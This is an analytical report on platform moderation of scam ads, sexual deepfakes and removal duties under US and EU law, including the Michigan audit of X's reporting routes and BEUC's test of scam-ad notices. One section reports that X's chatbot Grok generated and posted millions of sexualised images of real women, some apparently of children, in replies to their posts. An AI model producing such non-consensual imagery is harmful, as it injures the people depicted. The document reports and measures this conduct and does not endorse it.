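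Even advertisers' pressure may not last. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, many advertisers complained about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The average price of a thousand views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, but recovered to $2.23 by 2024. Other things also affect these prices, so the recovery doesn't prove that advertisers stopped caring.

Stricter moderation also has drawbacks that a company may be right to consider. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, modelled a platform with a political majority and minority whose members dislike each other's posts, even polite ones. In the model, removing toxic posts gives the remaining ones a larger audience. Majority authors then get more approval, but minority authors may attract so much hostility that they post less, even though the rules treat both sides alike. Bao and Liu warn that user flags can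 make this worse if people report unpopular opinions as toxic. This is a good reason for caution in moderating hate speech, but it hardly applies to scams in which a stranger poses as a soldier to ask for money.

### When ignoring fraud becomes expensive

Making the platform pay for the harm would also change the calculation. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) found that platform liability is unnecessary if harmful firms can be made to pay for all the harm they cause. If they can't, holding the platform liable for the rest gives it a reason to charge them more and to spend more on detecting and blocking them. Scammers who disappear with the money can't be made to pay, so the second case applies to them. Meta already charges suspected scammers more through penalty bids, but it keeps the extra money and the victims still bear the loss.

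Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, also found that liability encourages platforms to screen sellers who couldn't pay damages. But liability can give honest sellers less reason to make their products safe, so consumers don't always benefit. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, concluded that economics does not justify a broad legal shield for platforms.

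Meta's staff had made similar calculations. The company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, and it expected fines of up to $1 billion. Verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. If Europe and Britain made Meta liable for its users' scam losses, the cost could reach $9.3 billion, according to one internal analysis. That is nearly as much as verification could cost in total, which is about $9.9 billion including lost revenue.

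The threat of fines can work even when a company pays little. Germany's NetzDG law fines platforms that fail to remove hateful posts, and by 2022 Facebook had paid only €2 million under it. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz nevertheless found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that posts became less hateful after the law took effect, and that people used the moderated platforms more. The increase in use suggests that companies can overestimate the cost of moderation.

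Legal pressure on Meta over scams is growing. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against the company's handling of scam advertisements (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). In September, three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams had sued Meta (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). A bill before the US Congress would set strict deadlines for investigating users' scam reports, according to PYMNTS.

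Taiwan's regulators first asked Meta to verify financial advertisers and respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time, and in the following months it did not satisfy them. In 2024 they required it to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta complied because its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan.

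Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements have since fallen by 96% and those impersonating someone by 94%. The government also scans advertisements with an AI system and runs a portal where citizens can report fraud, so verification does not account for the whole decline. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. Staff concluded that verifying advertisers in only some countries would mostly move the scams to others.

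## Sexual deepfakes on X: the copyright route and the nudity route

The prospect of a lawsuit can change how a platform handles a report. In 2024, a team based mainly at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 as nudity posted without consent, and X had removed none of them three weeks later.

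### The Michigan audit

For their test, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures of five women who do not exist (*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024). The women were all white, looked 25 to 35 years old and were nude from the waist up. The team checked the faces with a facial recognition service and reverse image searches to make sure they matched no real person.

The researchers then opened ten X accounts within three days and made them as alike as possible. None had a profile picture or a biography, and each followed 10 to 15 popular accounts about sport, photography, cooking or pets. Every account posted all five pictures with the same three hashtags. The researchers reported the posts of five accounts for copyright and those of the other five for nudity, so each picture went through each route five times.

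Before reporting any images, the team waited at least ten days to see whether X would find them itself, but it did not. X allows adult nudity if the people shown consent, so nudity alone was no obvious reason for its software to remove the images.

Five more accounts, one for each invented woman, filed a separate report on every image. They used X's online forms because the menu on each post has no copyright option, so the audit did not test the ordinary report button. In both the nudity and copyright reports, the invented woman said she did not consent and demanded immediate removal. She also said that the photo showed her in the nudity reports, while in the copyright reports she said that she owned it and made several legal declarations, one under penalty of perjury.

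X took 20.3 hours on average to remove an image reported for copyright. It also temporarily suspended all five accounts that posted those images. X did not penalize or message the accounts in the nudity group, although it had promised in its policy to suspend the original poster of such an image immediately and permanently.

The 25 removals may reflect only five decisions, because X removed all the reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap. If X had picked five of the ten accounts at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five reported for copyright. The 0% removal rate for nudity reports is less certain. The true rate could be as high as 11% (the upper 95% bound) if X made 25 independent decisions, and as high as 45% if it made only five.

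The university's ethics board did not regulate the study, because technically it had no human subjects. Qiwei and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers can't rely on such boards alone. They chose X over Reddit so that volunteer moderators wouldn't have to see the images. They did not promote the posts, which drew about eight views each.

The researchers also filed copyright claims on AI-generated pictures, arguing that audits sometimes have to break a platform's rules. US copyright law generally doesn't protect a picture without a human author, so the claims X accepted were probably invalid. The nudity reports were also untrue, since the women did not exist. But X had no way of knowing either of these things, and it should have taken both kinds of report seriously based on the information it had.

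### What a copyright notice threatens

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from copyright claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a platform from those claims if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. If the platform ignores the notice, it loses that protection and the copyright owner can sue it. No such law applied to reports made through X's nudity form in 2024. X had written its nudity policy itself and faced no legal penalty for failing to apply it.

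Even a small risk of a lawsuit can make review worthwhile. Suppose that handling a report costs $5, and that ignoring a copyright notice carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $30,000 judgment. Ignoring the notice then costs $30 on average, six times as much as handling it. Ignoring a nudity report costs nothing in court, so the company saves $5 unless it values the victim's goodwill or its own reputation more. (These figures are invented.)

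The audit can't prove that liability caused the difference, because the two routes also differed in other ways. X received more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, enough to justify a specialised and perhaps largely automated process. When the team sent a short copyright notice in a trial run, X asked for more information, so it was checking notices for completeness, either by hand or with software. Automation could well explain the speed, but the law is the most likely reason that X had a working process for copyright and apparently none for nudity.

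Identity checks may have played a part. Qiwei and colleagues list an official ID as a requirement of the nudity form but not of the copyright form, and they don't say what they supplied. X may have set the nudity reports aside as incomplete. If so, it never told those who filed them, though it did ask for the details missing from the short copyright notice.

X may also have failed to act on the nudity reports because so few people had seen the images. If X ranks these reports by how far a post is likely to spread, as Meta does with its reports, a picture with eight views would stay at the bottom of the queue. X might have acted on an image that thousands of people had seen. Copyright notices evidently did not wait in such a queue, because X removed the equally obscure images in the copyright group within a day.

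Reviewers can't tell from a nude picture whether the woman agreed to its publication, so X could also argue that consent is hard to judge. Copyright reports raise a similar problem, because reviewers can't tell from a picture who owns it. Copyright law deals with this by letting the platform rely on a signed declaration and giving the poster a chance to object. A nudity form could work the same way, though it would also attract false reports, for instance from people who want to drive a sex worker off the site.

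A temporary backlog is a poor explanation for the unanswered nudity reports. The team filed the copyright reports about a week later, and X dealt with them while the nudity reports were still waiting.

### Why copyright helps few victims

Claiming copyright seldom works for victims of deepfakes, although the audit might suggest it as a remedy. The same team's companion study, *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives several reasons why. The team collected copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, a database at Harvard, and followed 70,502 reported web addresses. Websites had removed only 4% of the material within 48 hours, and more than half was still online after 60 days.

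X's 100% removal rate is therefore not typical for copyright notices. X is a large American company that copyright owners can easily sue. Many of the sites that host intimate images are small, and those outside the United States face little risk from American copyright law. This difference is consistent with X having responded to the threat of liability, although sites that specialise in such images also have other reasons to keep them.

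Most deepfake victims can't truthfully report the image as an infringement of their copyright. Copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, which may be the abuser if the picture was secretly filmed or leaked. If someone puts a woman's face on another body, she may own the copyright in the selfie they used, but not necessarily in the deepfake.

Victims who do own the copyright have to give their legal name, address and contact details, which the platform passes on to the person who posted the image. In the Michigan audit, X emailed the full report to each account it suspended. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could reveal her address by asking X to remove a photo.

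A notice also removes only the reported copy. The Michigan team tested this on X by posting the same picture twice and reporting one post. The other stayed up, even when the same account had posted both.

Victims often don't know that an image exists. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They count 50 members as affected, 46 of them women, but that total includes search results for pages that had disappeared or perhaps never existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 had their details displayed beside a link to an AI tool for undressing people. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU's rules for depending on victims to find and report such images.

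Since the Michigan audit, the US Take It Down Act has given victims a legal route for intimate images, with a 48-hour deadline. The audit's 0% removal rate therefore dates from when X's nudity policy was voluntary. More recent figures on X's response to reports cover other kinds of content. In October 2026, X's first quarterly report to Ofcom showed that X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster. Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

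### When X's own AI made the images

In the Michigan audit, X was judging pictures that other people had made and posted. At the end of 2025, X's own chatbot, Grok, began producing sexual deepfakes in large numbers. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X, and it has a public account on the site. A user could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini, and the account would post the altered picture in the same thread.

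Users were already making such requests when, according to The Independent, X introduced a photo-editing feature on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

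Riana Pfefferkorn, who surveyed online services about abuse detection in 2021, pointed out in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* that the victim was certain to see the image because Grok posted it among the replies to her own post. Victims could therefore recognize this abuse easily, whereas reports about synthetic personas usually fail at the recognition stage.

### How outsiders measured the scale

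Three organisations estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised, and none used complaints. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected images without filtering by content. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, classified a random sample with the help of AI.

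| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal clothing | 53% | none given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | people of any age or sex in sexual positions, revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% | 3 million of 4.6 million |

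The estimates are closer than their totals suggest. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so roughly 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way. This is close to the *New York Times* estimate of 41%, though the dates and definitions differ. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

The Center's main estimate is based on 20,000 randomly chosen images, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The definition matters far more, because counting swimwear adds many pictures that would be unremarkable if the person had chosen to publish them. None of the three estimates accounts for consent, so they probably include images of some people who, like Musk, were happy to share the result.

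The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and software or people may also have misjudged ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's evidence does not establish that, because the Center included swimwear in its definition of sexualised images and did not test whether each image was illegal.

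User reports could not have produced these estimates, because many people never report what they see and only X has the numbers. Even the regulator, Ofcom, learned the details late. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told members of the British Parliament in October 2026 that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok had done, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

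Outside sampling also has a weakness, because it needs access to the posts. The *New York Times* got its count of Grok's images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual AI images on the site, many of which did not come from Grok.

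### What X did with complaints

Much less is known about how X handled individual reports. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, reported sexualised images that Grok had made of her, including one that showed her at 14. X removed some and told her that others broke no rules, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. The Center, which campaigns against pornography, does not give the number of reports or X's reasons.

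In another case, a bikini picture was still on X more than 24 hours after users wrote in the comments that they had reported it under EU law. heise online, which describes the case in *X fails to intervene*, could not confirm that they had filed the reports. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who publicly told Grok to delete a picture of her at once, which was a complaint but not a report through X's form.

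Grok itself answered some complaints. On 2 January, its account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and referred one user to the FBI and an American child protection hotline to file formal reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. A language model generated the reply, so it is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

These cases show that some victims got little help, but they can't show how common underresponse was. Nobody is known to have repeated the Michigan audit during the episode, and doing so with Grok would have required making more such images.

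Even a well-run reporting system would have struggled with the volume. The Center's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If users had reported every image and each report took 30 seconds to review, X would have needed about 95 reviewers on duty at all times. Changing what Grok would generate was far more efficient. The share of its images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

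### X's changes to Grok

The company's first public response held users responsible. On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the time zone, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards, so X was now charging for the capability people were complaining about.

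In mid-January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this block applied worldwide, while X blocked newly generated images of this kind only in countries where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

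In April 2026, X's safety team said it prohibited users from undressing real people with the company's tools. In June, *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the companies did not answer *WIRED*'s questions, but the images disappeared soon afterwards. An enquiry from journalists also brought quick results when Reuters asked Meta about scam advertisers.

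### Judging complaints about its own product

A platform that receives a report about its own AI has a conflict of interest. X can blame the user when an upload breaks the rules, but if it finds that a picture from Grok was illegal, it admits that its own product made and published it. The same finding may apply to thousands of other pictures, and victims and regulators could use the admission against X. According to Clubic, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing to go public.

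X also benefited from the attention Grok attracted. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. According to internal documents described in press reports that Vergnolle cites, the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025.

None of this proves that X rejected reports because they concerned Grok. In the 2024 audit, it ignored nudity reports about images unrelated to its own AI. A fair test would compare reports about similar images from Grok and from other tools. The legal risk could also make X more willing to act on reports about Grok, since it controls the generator and can prevent many more images by fixing a fault that one report reveals. Someone outside X would need to see the reports to check whether it does this.

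Regulators may now get that view. Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026, and in October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom narrowed the remaining work to illegal content and X's reporting and complaints systems, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). French and Californian authorities also opened investigations in January.

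The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it in the annual risk reports that EU law requires. None of the three reports X has published assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. It applies to the tools themselves, so authorities can enforce it without waiting for a victim to find and report each image.

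## The 48-hour removal duty in the United States

Since 19 May 2026, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms in the United States to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request if the person shown did not consent to its publication. The Act, which passed with bipartisan support, covers both real and AI-made images. A request under the Act is a notice, meaning a report filed through a channel the law requires, and it creates duties that an ordinary user report does not.

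### How a removal request works

The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, including messages, images, videos and games. It also applies to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whoever supplies it. Broadband providers and email services are exempt, as are sites that mostly carry material they choose themselves, such as news sites with comment sections.

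Only the person in the image, or someone she has authorised, can request removal. She must be identifiable from her face or another feature, such as a birthmark. She doesn't need an account on the platform, according to business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty.

The request must be in writing and contain the depicted person's signature (which can be electronic), her contact details and enough information for the platform to find the image. She must also briefly state her good-faith belief that she did not consent, and add anything that would help the platform confirm this. Rosenfeld and Myers (2025) point out in *2025 Take It Down Act* that the Act does not require the platform to check her identity.

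The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. Within that time, it must remove the reported material and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". In the Michigan audit, by contrast, X left up a second copy of a picture after a copyright notice. The duty to remove copies does not cover a new picture that an AI tool makes from the same source photo, because the new picture is not identical, so the victim has to file another request.

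A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the facts made the image's publication appear unlawful. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to object or to have it restored. The procedure resembles copyright takedown but differs in several ways.

| | Copyright notice | Request under the Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
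| Poster's right to object | yes, through a counter-notice | none |
| Penalty for a knowingly false notice | yes | none in the Act |
| Who can act against a platform that ignores a valid notice | the copyright owner, in court | the FTC |

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim can only complain to the FTC, which decides whether to investigate and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

### The first months

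Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store, which let users report an app for pornography but had no dedicated form.

Some of the forms were hard to find. TikTok had one online but no dedicated option that Indicator could find in the app. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and required people to log in. On Instagram, a small note at the bottom of a screen led to a form outside the app. X, by contrast, offered an option that named the Act. People who searched the web for a form could also see advertisements for paid removal services, sometimes above the free forms.

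For *Mapping the Burden*, Harvard researchers Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. They found that X's policy still described pictures "taken" without consent, which fits a deepfake poorly, and that Google's did not mention AI-generated images. A victim reading either policy might reasonably conclude that it didn't cover her case.

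Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to about a dozen large companies, advising them to give every request a number, tell the person whether they had removed the image, and explain any refusal. These steps would address one of the most common complaints about user reporting, that platforms don't answer. The Act doesn't require them, though, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that its ambiguous wording leaves companies wide latitude to decide what counts as compliance.

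The day after the duty began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that appeared to have no process for removal requests. Their "nudify" tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude. The FTC also opened a portal, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. Each complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform. A victim whose request fails has to file this second report, and her picture may still stay up because the FTC can't remove it. Her complaint is more useful as evidence that the platform is ignoring people.

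By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, but the agency may also lack resources. According to CyberScoop, Ferguson told a congressional subcommittee in 2025 that the agency would need more resources, including a separate computer system to hold explicit material. Its proposed budget that year was flat, at $425.7 million. In *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026), advocates said that strong implementation would require taking companies to court.

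Prosecutors have been quicker to use the Act's criminal provisions, which ban publishing such images or threatening to. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). In September a court passed the first sentence in a case under the Act, giving James Strahler 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act's maximum is two years for an offence against an adult and three for one against a minor, so other charges or multiple counts must account for much of his sentence. Neither case addressed whether platforms respond to removal requests.

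No platform appears to have published how many removal requests it has received, and the Act doesn't require it to. In her Techdirt article *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn asked companies to report how many requests they received, what share they accepted, how long they took and how many images they later restored. She thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable date. Snap published its figures for the second half of 2025 on 30 June 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, its figures for the first full half-year under the duty will appear in mid-2027.

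Nobody is known to have filed test requests since the duty began. Repeating the Michigan audit would be difficult because a request about an invented woman would be invalid, since she is not an identifiable individual. A real volunteer who let researchers post her picture would have consented to its publication, so her request would be false. Researchers could instead follow requests from actual victims, with their permission, perhaps through a helpline. This would show how long platforms take to respond without anyone posting another image.

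### The risk of removing too much

Civil-liberties groups warned Congress that the removal process would invite abuse. A platform has two days to judge a request and faces a large penalty for wrongly refusing it but none for wrongly granting it. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech. Donald Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

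Some victims' advocates share part of this concern. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, called the removal process "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguards against false complaints. According to Harlan and colleagues, the group also objected that people could have no recourse when platforms remove their lawful images.

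The pressure to remove images depends on how often the FTC acts. As with Meta's bans on advertisers, the company's threshold for removing an image is *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is now its loss from removing a lawful image and *M* is its expected loss from ignoring a valid request. Suppose *W* is $10, the company's loss from annoying a user. If the FTC fines the company $53,088 for one in every 100 valid requests it ignores, *M* is about $531, and the company should remove any image with more than a 2% chance of being unlawful. If the FTC fines it for one in 10,000, *M* is about $5, and the threshold rises to 65%.

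Frequent fines would therefore make the critics' fear realistic, but if fines were rare, a company would have little financial reason to act on doubtful requests. Pfefferkorn expects both outcomes, with platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, facing few consequences while more politically vulnerable ones hurry to comply. The calculation probably overstates the pressure in one respect, because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", a standard that may excuse an occasional honest mistake.

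Harlan and colleagues defend removing images first and checking afterwards. They argue that leaving a nonconsensual intimate image online does far more harm than temporarily hiding a lawful one. If it does nine times as much harm, a platform should remove the image whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds 10%. This is a good argument if the removal is temporary. For that reason, they want a strong appeals process and regret that the Act doesn't require one. If a platform never restores a sex worker's pictures, the sex worker loses income, and the person who filed the false request can file another the next day.

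No direct evidence yet shows how often false requests succeed. The closest comparison comes from Europe and concerns comments, not intimate images. Germany's NetzDG required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, while France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law on free speech grounds. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from the Future of Free Speech project for comments that disappeared during two weeks in 2023.

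| | Share of comments that disappeared | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Facebook, France | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| YouTube, France | 7.2% | 87.5% |

On both platforms, Germany had a larger share of legal comments among those that disappeared, as critics of deadlines would predict. But Facebook comments disappeared half as often in Germany as in France. The figures include comments that users deleted themselves or that broke a platform's own rules, so they don't show that the German deadline caused any of the removals.

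### Whether 48 hours is soon enough

Truong and colleagues also examined how much a delay matters. They used a public EU database in which platforms record their moderation decisions, and took the removals from 2024 that five platforms had explicitly attributed to illegal content. For each one they measured the time from posting to removal. They then fitted a curve in which the share of illegal items still online after time *t* is

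e^(−*t*/τ),

where τ is the average time an item stays up. They estimated τ at 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. For non-consensual intimate imagery on TikTok, based on 12,271 removals, it was also 6 days.

To estimate how far illegal posts spread in that time, the team simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links, taken from Twitter data. At each step, an account could post something new, reshare a post from its feed or do nothing. Accounts were more likely to reshare posts that were appealing, recent and popular. Each illegal post had a fixed chance of removal at every step, which the team set to match a chosen value of τ. They ran the simulation 70 times for each setting and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

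When removal took less than about nine hours on average, it prevented 95% to 100% of the spread. When it took one day on average, it reduced views by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how common illegal posts were in people's feeds.

The study gives results for average removal times, not for a 48-hour deadline. On its curve, a platform that took one day on average to remove an item would still have about 14% of items online after 48 hours. To remove 99% within the deadline, it would need an average of about 10 hours, which is close to the average at which spread nearly stops in the model. A platform that reliably met the deadline could prevent most views if the 48 hours began when someone posted the image.

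But the 48 hours start when the victim files a request. If she finds and reports the image after five days and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the image stays up for seven days. Even if the platform took only nine hours, the image would stay up for almost five and a half days. Truong and colleagues note that in 2024 most platforms already reported a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the item. A two-day limit may change little on those platforms, but it could matter far more on X, which had left the Michigan team's nudity reports unanswered for three weeks.

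The simulation has several weaknesses as a guide to intimate images. It assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as other posts, and it leaves out recommended posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. The delays come from platforms' own records, and the team excluded X because its data looked suspicious. Counting early views also misses a harm that late removal can still prevent. Pfefferkorn found that victims fear the image will come up whenever an employer or a new partner searches for their name.

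### Abuse outside the Act

The Act doesn't cover synthetic personas, scam messages or political deepfakes, so the Scottish councillor could not have used it against the fake video of her even if she had lived in the United States. It also excludes some sexualised images. Pfefferkorn points out that bikini and lingerie pictures technically fall outside its definition, which leaves out many of the images Grok made. The definition would probably also have excluded the Instagram video of a woman in a tight dress, although the Act would have let her friend file a request with her permission.

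Someone who doesn't know about an image can't ask a platform to remove it, and the Act does not require platforms to search for images that nobody has reported. Harlan and colleagues warn that a victim who searches for images herself can push them higher in search results, and that an abusive partner with spyware on her phone may see what she is doing. StopNCII.org, a voluntary service, lets people register an intimate image so that participating platforms can block copies, but a victim can't register a deepfake until she has found it.

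The duty may not cover private messages. The FTC counts messaging services as covered platforms, but the duty applies to an image "published on" a platform, and the Act doesn't say whether sending a picture to one person or a closed group counts as publishing it. Even if it does, the victim has to tell the platform where the image is. According to Indicator, many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups, through disappearing messages that victims can't see. These victims depend on someone in the group to tell them.

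## Tests of user reporting under European Union law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers far more kinds of abuse than the Take It Down Act. People can use the DSA to report any illegal content, including scams, and to challenge a platform that refuses to act. But it sets no 48-hour deadline, and other laws define what is illegal.

### From notice to appeal

Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to accept notices about illegal content from any person or organisation. *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin, 2025) summarises platforms' duties under the article. The reporting tool must be easy to use, close to the content, and at least as accessible as the tool for reporting breaches of the platform's own rules. One notice can cover several items. The platform must decide promptly and objectively, tell the reporter the outcome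 and how to contest it, and disclose any automation it used.

Users who report content must explain why it is illegal, and the explanation must be "adequately substantiated". EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* traces this wording to a court case between L'Oréal and eBay. The requirement is meant to protect platforms from becoming liable just because they know in general that their service carries illegal content. A platform can become liable if it receives a specific, well-explained notice and leaves the content up. This gives it a reason to take notices seriously, but also to prefer that people report content under its own rules instead.

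If the platform rejects a notice, Article 20 gives the reporter at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Under Article 21, the reporter can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has certified for their expertise and independence. Platforms can still reject these notices. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

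### The BEUC test

BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) is the largest published test of user reporting under European Union law for scam advertisements. BEUC is a federation of more than 40 national consumer organisations. Between December 2025 and March 2026, BEUC and 13 consumer groups sent Meta, TikTok and Google 893 notices about financial advertisements visible in 13 countries.

The groups found most of the ads by searching the platforms' public ad libraries for words such as "loan", "cash" and "cryptocurrency". They chose ads that seemed blatantly illegal. Some came from lenders not listed in the EU's registers of authorised firms, while others promised fast money without checks or described crypto investments as safe. The groups reported each ad through the platform's reporting tool, gave their reasons and recorded the response. They complained to the platform about some refusals,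 but took none to an outside dispute body.

| Platform | Notices | Removed after the notice | Notice rejected | Notice ignored | Ad gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
| Google | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |
| All three | 893 | 243 (27%) | 297 (33%) | 168 (19%) | 185 (21%) |

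Together, the platforms rejected or ignored 52% of the notices. TikTok removed the smallest share, mainly because many of the ads were already gone when it reviewed them. Of the ads still up, TikTok removed 35% and Meta 32%. Google's 60% comes from only 30 notices, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

BEUC's members relied on their own legal judgement, so BEUC could not be as sure that its notices were valid as the NATO centre was that the accounts it had paid for were fake. BEUC acknowledges that a few of the ads were open to interpretation. An ad for a fast loan may also break consumer credit law without being a scam. But mistaken notices could explain the results only if they were very common. If a fifth of the notices were invalid and the platforms correctly rejected all of them, the platforms would still have rejected or ignored 40% of the valid ones.

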